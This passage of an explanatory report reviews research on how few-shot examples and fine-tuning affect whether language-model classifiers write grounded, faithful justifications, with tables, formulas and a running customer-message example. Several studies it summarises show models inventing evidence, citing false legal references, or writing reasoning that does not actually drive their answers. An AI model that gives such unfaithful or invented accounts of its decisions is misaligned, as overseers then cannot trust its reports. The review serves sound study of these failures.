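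The test suggests that details of an example can be expected to end up in justifications when the example closely resembles the new message but differs in the detail that matters. It does not measure how often details of examples end up there, because it used made-up endings rather than facts about customers.

Models can also copy more loosely. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) describes "semantic leakage", in which unrelated content in a prompt influences the output. In the title's example, a model is told that a person likes yellow and says the person drives a school bus for a living. Leakage appeared in every model tested, and was greater in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. A prompt full of examples about rain and kettles gives a model more unrelated content to draw on.

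A simple program can detect some of this copying by listing the names, numbers and nouns that appear in both a justification and an example but not in the message. It would flag "courier" here, though it would miss a paraphrase such as "driver". The shop can also change "courier" to "drone" in the example and run the parcel message again. If the new justification mentions a drone, the detail came from the example.

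Few-shot examples also don't reliably stop a model from using outside knowledge. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), Llama 2 models answered questions from documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. Adding solved examples helped them use the documents overall, but the smaller model still gave the answer it had learned in training about as often as before. The larger model gave that answer more often on two sets of questions.

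### An early test on four models

Ye and Durrett compared prompts whose examples contained only answers with prompts whose examples also contained justifications. Besides the artificial stories, they used questions about short paragraphs, some of them deliberately misleading, and the *e-SNLI* task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each test set had 250 items, and the prompts contained 16, 6 and 32 examples respectively. The table gives the accuracy of the two strongest of the four models:

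| Model and task | Answers only | Justification first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, stories | 54.8 | 58.5 | 53.6 |
| InstructGPT, paragraphs | 53.2 | 58.2 | 51.5 |
| InstructGPT, *e-SNLI* | 56.8 | 41.8 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002, stories | 72.0 | 86.9 | 81.1 |
| text-davinci-002, paragraphs | 77.7 | 82.4 | 77.2 |
| text-davinci-002, *e-SNLI* | 69.1 | 75.6 | 69.4 |

Only text-davinci-002 gained on all three tasks, and only when it wrote the justification first. Its results still depended heavily on the choice of examples. On *e-SNLI*, it gained 6.5 points, less than the standard deviation of 7.6 points across different sets of examples. OPT and GPT-3 had mixed results. OPT fell from 40.5% to 29.6% on the stories when it wrote the justification first.

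The justifications on the stories are the clearest evidence that examples can teach a model the form of a justification without teaching it to stick to the facts. Every justification in the examples followed the same pattern, such as "Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle", and was true of its story. InstructGPT always reproduced the pattern, but when it answered before justifying, it still invented something in almost half of its justifications.

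All these prompts contained examples, so the experiment does not show whether zero-shot justifications would have been better or worse.

### Using false justifications to find wrong answers

Ye and Durrett found that on the stories, when InstructGPT gave its answer before its justification, a false justification was a good sign that the answer was wrong.

A program split each justification into its two claims and checked whether each appeared word for word in the story. If either was missing, the program rejected the answer and tried the model's next most probable one, up to a total of five candidates. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8% without changing the model or the prompt.

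Real text rarely repeats a claim word for word, so on the other two tasks Ye and Durrett used the overlap in words. For each sentence of a justification, they computed the share of its words that also appear in the best-matching paragraph:

v(sentence) = max over paragraphs of (words shared with the paragraph / words in the sentence)

The score v of the whole justification is that of its worst sentence, because a single invented sentence is enough to make it ungrounded. For *e-SNLI*, they simply measured overlap with the first of the two sentences. They then adjusted the model's label probabilities p with a small formula:

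adjusted p = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

Here [p; v] is the list of probabilities with the overlap score added at the end. W and b are numbers fitted to additional items, which need correct labels but no human-written justifications. Softmax turns the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. This process is called calibration.

With 128 labelled items in total, calibration raised InstructGPT's accuracy on *e-SNLI* from 59.4% to 68.5%. Calibration using only the probabilities reached 65.4%, so about three of the nine points came from the justifications. On the paragraph questions, Ye and Durrett used calibration to decide which answers to withhold. It ranked reliable answers above unreliable ones somewhat better than the model's confidence did.

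Word overlap is a crude measure of groundedness, as Ye and Durrett acknowledge. In the parcel example, "The customer reports that the courier brought the parcel two days late" shares 7 of its 12 words with the message. "The customer reports a late parcel" is sound but shares only 3 of its 6 words, so the sentence with the invented courier scores higher. The method may help find wrong labels across a large collection, but it cannot establish whether an individual justification is grounded.

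The exact check on the stories improved accuracy because false justifications usually accompanied wrong answers. But Ji and colleagues found faulty explanations for about a third of correct labels. In a classifier like theirs, rejecting every answer with a faulty explanation would discard many correct labels.

### Closer to human wording

A later study by Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025), *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, compared zero-shot and few-shot explanations directly. It had four models explain 840 sentence pairs from *e-SNLI* and 750 health claims paired with medical evidence. The few-shot prompts contained four human-written explanations. Every prompt included an instruction not to reveal the label.

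On *e-SNLI*, the examples brought the wording slightly closer to human explanations. GPT-4o mini's score for shared words rose from 0.333 to 0.366, and the other three models also improved. On the health claims, the same score rose for one model and fell slightly for three. A language model also rated the explanations for clarity, coherence and structure. These ratings barely changed, and on *e-SNLI* they fell for three of the four models. Dhaini and colleagues conclude that the examples did not significantly improve the explanations.

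The researchers then gave the explanations to other classifiers as extra input. Small models given GPT-4o mini's explanations in training on *e-SNLI* gained 19.4 points of accuracy from the zero-shot versions and 17.1 from the few-shot versions. With Llama 3's explanations, the few-shot versions helped more, adding 14.2 points compared with 11.3 for the zero-shot versions. Neither version had a general advantage.

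These results don't measure hallucination, because an explanation can share many words with a human one and still get the deciding fact wrong. They suggest only that four examples did little to improve the style of explanations that these models could already write fluently.

### More citations, true and false

The bar exam study did count hallucinations. Three models each answered 21 questions with three different prompts, and an annotator checked every reference to a law or precedent in the resulting 189 essays. The zero-shot prompt contained only the question and general instructions. The few-shot prompt added questions and sample answers from earlier years, and the third prompt also supplied the text of relevant statutes.

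| Model | Prompt | References | False references | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Zero-shot | 681 | 236 | 34.7% |
| o3 | Few-shot | 574 | 177 | 30.8% |
| o3 | Few-shot with statutes | 552 | 126 | 22.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Zero-shot | 144 | 21 | 14.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Few-shot | 301 | 53 | 17.6% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Few-shot with statutes | 356 | 18 | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o | Zero-shot | 103 | 12 | 11.7% |
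| GPT-4o | Few-shot | 139 | 16 | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | Few-shot with statutes | 166 | 17 | 10.2% |

With sample answers in the prompt, Claude 3 Opus cited more than twice as many authorities. It had presumably learned that a good answer cites the law, but it had no new source of law to cite. The share of false references rose only slightly, but their number rose from one per essay to about two and a half. Even so, the experts' average mark for its essays rose from 22.3 to 30.4 out of 100.

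When the prompt also supplied statutes, Claude 3 Opus cited even more references and got far fewer of them wrong. o3 improved too, while GPT-4o hardly changed. The statutes could not help directly with precedents, which the models still had to recall. Across all the essays, 66.9% of references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of references to laws.

The study did not test statutes without sample answers, so the statutes might have worked equally well alone. One annotator made all the judgements. A classifier's one-sentence justification also has far less room for citations than an exam essay. But if a moderator's examples all cite a numbered rule and the prompt omits the rules, the examples encourage the model to supply a rule number from memory.

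### Choosing and ordering examples

An example with a correct label and a sound justification can still be a bad example. Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, define the usefulness of example i in a set D by what happens to the expected error rate R when it is left out:

usefulness of i = R(D without i) − R(D)

If removing the example lowers the error rate, its usefulness is negative, even though nothing in the example is wrong.

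Qiu and colleagues put 32 labelled sentences into prompts for sentiment classification. They edited some of the sentences and corrected the labels to match. For example, "I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say…", and its label changed from positive to negative. The edited examples lowered accuracy on ordinary sentences, in some cases below the zero-shot level. The harm was greater for smaller models and grew with the number of edited examples. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models start treating the negations as part of the labelling rule.

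The shop could make the same mistake. If every example of a delivery complaint includes the words "I don't want a refund", the model may rely on those words to identify delivery complaints. The parcel message lacks them, so the model might label it "refund request" and justify the label with a made-up demand for money.

Using too few examples can also distort the labels. Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, asked five models to sort 200 news articles into four categories. The table shows the macro F1 for different numbers of examples:

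| Model | None | One | Two | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.78 |

A prompt with one or two examples leaves out at least two of the four categories, and a model may then favour the labels it has seen. *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025) lists related tendencies from earlier research, including a preference for the most common label among the examples and for the most recent one. That can't be the whole explanation here, since Llama 3.1 8B did worse with eight examples than with any other number except zero. Dwivedi and Soni used a single pool of examples in a fixed order, so another selection might have produced different curves.

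*Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that performance varied more between different orders as the number of worked reasoning examples grew. It also found that the common practice of choosing the examples that most resemble the new item worked for tasks without reasoning but failed on reasoning tasks, where similar questions may need different procedures. For the message "My parcel came late and I want my money back", the most similar example might be "My parcel came late", which has the other label and a justification that would be wrong here. Anyone who uses few-shot prompts should therefore try several selections and orders, and check the justifications as well as the labels each time.

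### Examples labelled by another model

A model can label solved examples to save human work. *SHROOM-INDElab at SemEval-2024 Task 6* (Allen, Polat and Groth, 2024) describes a system that did this in a competition to detect hallucinations. Entrants had to decide whether a model's definition, paraphrase or translation was a hallucination, given the input and an acceptable answer. The system ranked fourth in one track and sixth in the other.

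GPT-4 first labelled 64 unlabelled items of each type, zero-shot and several times over. The share of runs that returned "hallucination" served as a probability p. To pick examples, the system computed

F₀(p) = p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is the negative of the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It reaches its maximum of 0 when all runs agree and its minimum when they split evenly, so the system favoured items on which GPT-4 was consistent. A second term was meant to favour variety among any further examples with the same label, but the printed formula penalises an example for differing from those already chosen. This probably made no difference to the competition entry, which used only one example per label.

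Allen and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt one after another and measured the effect with GPT-3.5. Removing the examples raised accuracy but slightly weakened the correlation with the share of human votes. Removing the descriptions of the task and the role changed little, but removing the definition of hallucination clearly reduced performance.

Errors in the example labels are one possible cause. Even in its few-shot version, the GPT-4 classifier agreed with the human majority on only 81% of a validation set, so some of the labels it gave to the examples were probably wrong. Choosing the items it labelled most consistently should remove many errors, but not those it makes consistently. The selection also favours easy cases, which give a model little information about where the boundary between classes lies.

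The number of examples may also have mattered. Allen and colleagues ran the test with one example per label, and accuracy rose in a separate experiment when they used two. They did not try the same examples with human labels, which would settle the question directly. The examples taught only labels, so the result is not evidence about justifications. A model-written justification would be riskier to copy than a label, because it could teach the classifier to cite facts that are missing from the text.

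### Newer and reasoning models

Several recent tests suggest that examples help strong models less than they helped GPT-3, and sometimes hurt their performance. In *Absurd World* (2026), which sets puzzles in worlds with altered rules, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-0528 solved every puzzle without examples, but only 88% to 98% with them, depending on the rules.

But examples can still help when they contain information that the instructions leave out. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to work out an unfamiliar arrangement of fruit names and name the fruit two steps to the right. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6.1-Terra improved substantially as the number of examples grew, and exceeded 80% accuracy with 32. A shop whose staff follow an unwritten convention, such as treating every broken item as a refund request, might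 see a similar benefit. If someone can state the convention in a sentence, though, adding it to the definition is simpler and keeps every prompt shorter than examples would.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, looked at why examples can hurt. They tested small, older models on school mathematics and compared human-written solutions with solutions that each model had written itself:

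| Model | No examples | Eight human-written solutions | Eight of the model's own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 74.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 79.3% | 75.8% |

Mathstral, a model specialised for mathematical reasoning, lost almost ten points with human-written examples but almost nothing with examples it had generated itself. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the loss to having to adapt to another style and format. Llama, a general-purpose model, improved with both kinds of examples, but the instruction "Let's think step by step" raised its score to 81.4% without any. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) similarly found that better examples outperformed a standard set but offered little or no improvement over zero-shot prompts.

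These experiments scored answers, not justifications, so they don't show whether examples reduce hallucination in current reasoning models. They do suggest that the shop could create examples by having its model justify a few messages in its own style and using the best results. Someone would still have to check each justification against its message, because Pushkin and colleagues kept only solutions with the correct final answer, and some of those still failed to justify it.

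## Fine-tuning on labels alone: better labels, uncertain justifications

Fine-tuning is an alternative to putting solved examples in the prompt, and it is often cheapest to train on labels alone. A shop that has sorted its messages by hand for years has thousands of labels but probably no written reasons for them. Training on those labels usually makes the model a better classifier, but the effect on its justifications is harder to predict because the training data contain none.

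### What the training rewards

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss. For an input x and a desired output made of the tokens w₁, …, wₙ, the loss is

loss = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *TLRD*, divide this formula by the number of tokens. The sum equals the negative log probability of the whole output, so reducing the loss makes the desired output more probable.

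In label-only fine-tuning, the desired output is the label y, and the loss is −log p(y | x). If the model gives "delivery complaint" a probability of 0.7 for the parcel message, the loss is 0.36; at 0.99, it is 0.01. The probabilities of the justification, p(j | x) and p(j | x, y), do not appear in the formula. Two models that give the labels the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if one describes every message accurately and the other always invents a demand for money.

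Fine-tuning on labels alone can still change the justifications, because the same weights produce both. The target output normally ends right after the label, so training also teaches the model to stop there.

Many researchers train only a small part of a model, using low-rank adapters (LoRA). They leave a weight matrix W unchanged and add the product of two much thinner matrices, B and A, to get W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and B and A share an inner dimension of 32, training adjusts 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model, but while the adapter is in place, it affects every token the model writes, including those in a justification.

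### Judging whether a picture persuades

In their persuasion study, Lee and colleagues tested label-only models by asking them to give reasons. The data were people's ratings, from 0 to 10, of how well AI-generated images conveyed a message. Because some people give high scores to everything, the researchers compared each score with the same person's other scores. A score above that person's upper quartile counted as a vote for "persuasive", and one below the lower quartile counted as a vote against. They kept an image only if at least 75% of the votes agreed, which left about 823 images for training and 206 for testing. No message appeared in both sets, and they repeated the experiment with five random splits.

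For label-only fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model whether the image conveyed the message persuasively and told it to answer only "Yes" or "No". After training, they asked the models to write a justification before the label. They also trained separate copies on written reasoning. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of persuasive and unpersuasive images that a model labels correctly. Guessing would give 50%.

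| Model | Untrained, label only | Untrained, justification first | Label-only fine-tuning, label only | Label-only fine-tuning, justification first | Trained on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.2 | 61.9 | 74.6 | 69.1 | 75.1 |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 65.2 | 56.9 | 73.7 | 64.3 | 74.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7 | 55.2 | 72.1 | 65.7 | 75.7 |
| LLaVA 1.6 7B | 50.6 | 52.0 | 72.9 | 65.8 | 72.5 |

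Label-only fine-tuning raised balanced accuracy by 8.5 to 22.3 points. Asking the fine-tuned models for a justification before the label lowered it by 5.5 to 9.4 points. Qwen skipped the justification in 13.4% of cases and LLaVA in 86.4%. Gemma usually wrote one, but only 81.2% of its labels followed from the justification.

Lee and colleagues conclude that training on labels does not readily carry over to writing useful justifications. The table supports this, but it does not show that the training caused all of the loss in performance when models write a justification first. Phi and Gemma lost about as much this way before any training. When writing justifications first, all four models also did better after label-only training than before it.

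LLaVA's overall score fell by 7.1 points, although it wrote justifications for only 13.6% of the images. Purely guessing the labels for those images would have lowered the score by only about three points, so much of the fall must come from the unfamiliar prompt, not from bad reasoning.

The label-only models often failed to write a justification or wrote one that did not fit the label. Lee and colleagues did not check whether the justifications were grounded in the images, so the experiment does not show that these models hallucinated more.

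### The same models trained on reasoning

For the copies trained on reasoning, a larger model from the same family received each image with its correct label and generated explanations of why the label was right. The seven kinds of prompt differed in whether they called for evidence against the label as well as for it, and in whether they covered the whole scene or single details. Each of the four models was trained on about 5,700 of these explanations.

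The resulting labels were about as good as those from label-only fine-tuning. The differences were statistically significant only for Phi and Gemma, and the difference for Phi was small. (*Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) reports more consistent gains from adding explanations to the training data.) The justifications improved more clearly. On average, the judge rated 79.3% of them as grounded, compared with 61.5% for the untrained models, and the labels followed from the justifications more often.

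The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, where a model wrote a justification and then earned a reward only if its final answer was correct. On average, 67.6% of the justifications were grounded. On Qwen, this method did better than training on reasoning, so a reward based only on labels can sometimes change justifications.

However, the untrained models scored highest on average in a test of whether the cited evidence mattered, and LLaVA's score dropped notably after training on reasoning. Lee and colleagues had one model write an instruction for weakening that evidence in the image and another make the edit, then measured whether the classifier became less confident in its original label. They suspect that the training explanations listed minor details alongside decisive ones, and that the models learned to cite both.

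In samples from the four training sets, the judge rated only 79.9% to 85.6% of the training explanations as grounded, which probably limited what the models could learn. In another experiment, automatic checks flagged 22.6% of the explanations, and GPT-5 rewrote those that a further check confirmed as poor. With the corrected explanations, balanced accuracy rose slightly for two models and fell slightly for the other two. Label accuracy was therefore a poor indicator of whether the training explanations were true.

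### When the explanation disappears

Liang and colleagues found a similar problem in models that classify table rows containing details such as a person's age, education and location. One task was to predict the job category of users of the dating site OkCupid. Gemma 3 12B had a macro F1 of 50.3 zero-shot and 58.7 after label-only fine-tuning. When the researchers asked the fine-tuned model to explain its decisions, its score fell to 49.0, below the zero-shot score. Label-only models also often returned malformed text or just a label, a failure the researchers call explanation collapse.

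In one case, the fine-tuned Gemma classified a person with a non-technical job as a student. Its reason was that a "masters program" in the profile "strongly suggests a student" and that age and the other details were less important. The model had relied on a bad rule, since many people with a master's degree have jobs, but it had not invented the master's programme.

Label-only training does not always improve the model's labels either. Qwen3 8B scored 53.6 on the OkCupid task before training and 53.0 after. Its F1 on predicting loan defaults fell from 20.4 to 19.0.

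The damage can go further when training does not involve producing text at all. *CLSGen* (Yoon, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model through a separate output layer that gives only a classification. The model's written answers agreed less and less with that classification from the start, and turned into gibberish after the 11th pass through the data.

A shop that already has a label-only model could ask for the label first and the justification second. The model would then predict the label under the conditions it was trained for, but the justification could not affect it. Alternatively, the shop could remove the adapter before asking for the justification. The original model would probably write more fluently, but it would be justifying a label produced by different weights. Neither method makes the justification faithful, so someone would still have to check it against the message.

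### Cutting the reasoning short

*On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024) is an early study of whether fine-tuned models still use the reasoning they write. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 separately on medical exam questions (MedQA), common-sense questions about short passages (CosmosQA) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K). They tested the resulting models on all three kinds of question and on a second set of medical exam questions (MedMCQA). They trained the models on answers without reasoning, except in mathematics, where training on answers alone had not raised accuracy. For Llama, they used QLoRA, a version of low-rank adapters that saves memory by storing each frozen weight in four bits.

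They then asked the models to reason step by step and changed the reasoning in three ways before asking for the final answer again:

- Early termination: a program cuts the reasoning off after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps.
- Filler: a program replaces the remaining steps with "(...)".
- Paraphrase: another model rewords some of the steps without changing their meaning.

For each test, the researchers measured how often the final answer stayed the same. In the first two tests, an unchanged answer suggests that the missing steps were not needed. If a model labels the parcel message "delivery complaint" after one step out of four, it probably did not rely on the other three. In the paraphrase test, an unchanged answer is a good sign, because the answer should depend on the meaning of the reasoning, not its exact words.

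Fine-tuning had the clearest effect on Llama. After training on MedQA or CosmosQA, the model kept its answer more often when reasoning was missing and, on average, less often when the reasoning was reworded. Both changes suggest less faithful reasoning. The pattern was similar across three adapter sizes.

GPT-4's faithfulness hardly changed, but it was low even before fine-tuning, when the model usually gave the same answer after most of its reasoning had been removed. GPT-3.5 also changed little. Lobo and colleagues suggest that larger models need smaller adjustments to learn a new task, while Llama may have overfitted, learning the training questions too closely.

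Label-only fine-tuning may also make the reasoning less influential for a simpler reason. It raises p(y | x), the probability of the right answer given the question alone. If that probability is already close to 1, text between the question and the answer is unlikely to change it much. The reasoning would then be a worse explanation of the label, though not necessarily a less accurate description of the input.

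In one of the paper's examples, Llama's justifications failed in different ways before and after fine-tuning. The question described a man with a painful eye and mentioned a photograph that the model did not receive. Before fine-tuning, Llama hallucinated that the photograph "shows a characteristic dendritic ulcer", then argued for herpes simplex but chose the option for herpes zoster. After fine-tuning on MedQA, it repeated in step after step that the patient had eye pain and blurry vision and that this was serious. The symptoms were real, so a count of invented evidence would favour the fine-tuned model, although its reasoning no longer distinguished between the possible diagnoses.

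These models are now old, and the tests cover only reasoning written before the answer. The tests also give the same result whether the reasoning is useless or the answer becomes clear after the first step.

### Comparing the model's evidence with people's

A model that learns to classify messages correctly may also learn which words matter, and so give better evidence for its labels. Fayyaz and colleagues tested this in 2024 by fine-tuning three open models on labels from *e-SNLI*, from FEVER (claims to check against evidence) and from short biographies whose subjects' medical occupations the models had to identify. Accuracy rose sharply on *e-SNLI* and FEVER. Before fine-tuning, the models scored 31% to 38% on *e-SNLI*, about what guessing among three labels would give.

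The researchers then gave each model the correct label and asked it to list the most important words in the text. They used F1 to compare these lists with the words that people had marked. They also used the model's internal numbers to calculate how strongly each word influenced the label. The table shows the results on *e-SNLI*, where randomly chosen words scored 26.5.

| Model | Words the model listed, before | Words the model listed, after | Calculated influence, before | Calculated influence, after |
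|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.1 | 35.3 | 40.5 | 42.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.7 | 44.3 | 35.4 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.1 | 30.0 | 44.6 | 49.2 |

After training, the words that influenced the labels matched people's choices better, but the words the models listed matched them worse. Llama 3's lists were hardly better than random. Training on labels had apparently taught the models to use the right words but not to name them when asked. On the other two tasks, the agreement between the models' lists and people's changed by less than four points.

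Blanking out the listed words gave similar results on *e-SNLI*. It changed 16% of the fine-tuned Mistral's labels and 22% of Llama 3's, while blanking out random words changed 27% and 28%. Only Llama 2's lists did better than random words, with 33% of labels changed against 27%. The test puts the models' lists at some disadvantage, because a model may list too few words, or words that are not in the text.

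Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, applied Madsen and colleagues' three checks to two sizes of Tulu 2 on sentiment, entailment and news-topic tasks. Each explanation could name, blank out or change only one word. Label-only fine-tuning lowered the faithfulness score in 12 of 18 comparisons and raised it by less than 0.04 in the other six. The largest relative drops were on news topics, where every score fell by 43% to 60%. For example, the score for the smaller model's lists of important words fell from 0.248 to 0.127.

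Lower scores on these tests do not always mean worse explanations. Fayyaz and colleagues found that blanking out the listed words changed fewer labels after training on the biographies, which the models had classified accurately from the start. They suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned to recognise more clues, so removing a few no longer changed the label. The same could be true of news articles. If an article mentions a match, a goal and a referee, a good classifier will recognise it as sport even when one of these words is missing.

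None of these experiments used justifications in full sentences. A list of words taken from the message cannot contain an invented demand for money, so the experiments tested whether a model identifies the right evidence, not how often it invents evidence.

### Learning new facts and forgetting old ones

Fine-tuning can also increase hallucination by teaching a model facts it did not know. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues studied this in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), using short questions such as "What is the capital of France?" They first asked the model each question 20 times, with different examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model was always right and unknown if it was always wrong. They then trained mainly Qwen2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, and tested it on known facts left out of training.

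In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the format of the answers, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left the new facts out of the training, accuracy remained stable, so the new facts had caused the errors rather than fine-tuning itself.

Kaplan and colleagues found two ways to limit the damage. One is to train only the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different tokens. The other is self-distillation, which trains all the weights but penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself:

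loss = ordinary loss + λ · KL(earlier version ‖ current model)

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The earlier version is a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, when it has learned the format but none of the new facts.

| Training | New facts learned | Held-out facts still answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, known and new facts | 94.6% | 78.0% |
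| All weights, known facts only | not applicable | 95.8% |
| Attention layers only, known and new facts | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation, known and new facts | over 93% | about 91% |

Training only the attention layers protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones, which is fine if the aim is only to teach it a task. Self-distillation protects old facts while still letting the model learn new ones. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses. Accuracy on held-out facts fell from its peak by 7.4 points with ordinary training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with training of the attention layers only.

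To find out why accuracy on old facts falls, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model up to a million made-up facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 points with codes.

Their explanation is that a model stores facts about similar names in overlapping ways. If k_new and k_old are the vectors that represent a new and an old name inside the model, learning that the new place is in country a changes the score of country y for the old place by about

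η · ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

Here η is the training step size, u_y and u_a are vectors for the two countries, and ū is the average of the country vectors weighted by the model's current predictions. The last factor measures how much the two names overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece. A fact about a random code has little effect because the overlap is close to zero.

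### From factual questions to classification

Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination if the model used to answer the same question correctly. This is a different kind of error from an ungrounded justification. For example, a model that can no longer answer correctly where Milan is can still report accurately that a parcel came late.

Fine-tuning for most classification tasks is probably most similar to training on known facts only. If the message and the definitions contain everything needed to choose the label, the model learns a task but few new facts from the training data, so this source of error should be small.

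The risk is greater when the right label depends on information missing from the input. A fact-checking dataset that marks claims "true" or "false" without giving evidence teaches new facts, much like the questions in the experiment. The shop's data could pose a similar problem if staff labelled "My parcel came late again" as a refund request because the customer had asked for money by phone. Training on many such messages would teach the model to choose labels that the text does not support, and it could justify them only by inventing a reason.

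Kaplan and colleagues considered the related idea that fine-tuning teaches models to answer even when they don't know the answer. They argue that this cannot explain the forgetting, because the random codes were as unknown to the model as the made-up names but did little harm. However, they tested only questions that the model could answer before training. A greater willingness to guess would show up mainly on questions it could never answer, which are closer to cases where the text doesn't support the label.

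Self-distillation would not solve this problem either. Its penalty applies only to the tokens in the training outputs, so with label-only data it would keep the label probabilities close to the earlier model's but would not directly limit changes to the justifications. To limit those changes too, the shop would have to add written justifications to its training data.

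## Fine-tuning on justifications, and rewarding sound ones

In justification fine-tuning, each training example pairs an input with a label and a justification. The loss covers both, so the model learns to imitate the justifications, including any false claims in them.

### Where the justifications come from

People can write the justifications, as they did for *e-SNLI*, but a shop would need thousands of them. Most recent studies instead train a smaller student model on justifications written by a teacher, usually a larger model.

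Liang and colleagues gave their teacher model the correct label and asked it to explain why that label was plausible. This produces a justification for every example, even when the text does not support the label. For example, if staff filed "My parcel came late again" as a refund request because of a phone call, the teacher might write, "The customer wants compensation for repeated delays." The student model is trained to produce that sentence from the message alone, so it may invent the same demand for other late parcels.

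A teacher's reasoning can also refer to information that the student will never have. In *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026), the teacher saw the true diagnosis, and some of its reasoning contained phrases like "ground truth is X". A student that copied such a phrase would be citing evidence it had not received. The researchers trained one student on the original reasoning and another on a version from which a program had deleted those phrases. *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025) addresses the problem in the teacher's prompt, which gives the correct label but tells the teacher not to restate it in the explanation. Neither method removes facts that the teacher invented to fit the label.

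Lee and colleagues checked whether giving teacher models the label changed their explanations. The wording differed, but the meaning often stayed similar. However, the comparison covered only cases that the teacher had also labelled correctly on its own, where justifying the label required the least invention.

Another approach hides the correct label from the teacher and keeps only the justifications that lead to it. This filter checks only the label, so justifications containing false claims can pass. A teacher guessing at random between two labels would get the right one at least once in five independent tries with probability 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, and the filter would keep whatever justification came with the correct guess. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) also uses wrong justifications, by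 training the student to correct them.

### One label among sixty tokens

The usual loss is an average over all output tokens. If the justification has 60 tokens and the label has one, the label supplies one of the 61 terms. Raising the probability of the correct label from 0.5 to 0.99 then reduces the loss by only about 0.011. Making each token of the justification about 1% more probable would reduce it by the same amount.

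When the label comes last, it may not need much weight in the loss, because a justification such as "the customer does not ask for money back" almost determines it. The label then depends mainly on a few words of the justification, such as "not". But the loss gives "not" the same weight as "the", so a student can reach a low loss by writing fluent sentences in the teacher's style while still getting the deciding fact wrong.

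One remedy is to give the label's term a larger weight; a weight of 60 would make it count as much as the whole justification. Another is to mix in examples without justifications. In *LLM Rationale Distillation for Spacecraft Mechanism Health Monitoring* (2026), the training data contained each accepted justification twice, plus 2,400 examples with labels alone. The label-only comparison model trained on 8,000 records, so the two models differed in the amount of training as well as its content, as the paper acknowledges.

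### CLSGen: a separate output for the label

Yoon and colleagues designed CLSGen to prevent the collapse into gibberish that they had seen when they trained a model only to classify. It changes three parts of the process:

1. **Architecture.** Llama 3.1 8B keeps its normal output layer for writing text and gains a small second network that gives the probability of the label. This network reads the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any explanation.
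2. **Objective.** Training minimises the sum of two losses, one for the explanation followed by a written label, and one for the second network's prediction. The label therefore has a loss of its own, however long the explanation is.
3. **Data.** A reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, labels and explains each training text up to five times. The researchers keep the first well-formed explanation with the correct label, and discard the text if there is none.

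Two of the tasks were to predict from a hospital discharge note whether a patient would die within 30 or 90 days. The third was to decide whether the abstract of a medical paper supported a claim. The table shows AUROC, where random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Death within 30 days | Death within 90 days | Medical claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama prompted to state a probability | 0.660 | 0.626 | 0.903 |
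| Llama, vote over ten answers | 0.746 | 0.716 | 0.938 |
| Conventional neural network trained on labels | 0.858 | 0.836 | 0.853 |
| CLSGen | 0.859 | 0.857 | 0.946 |

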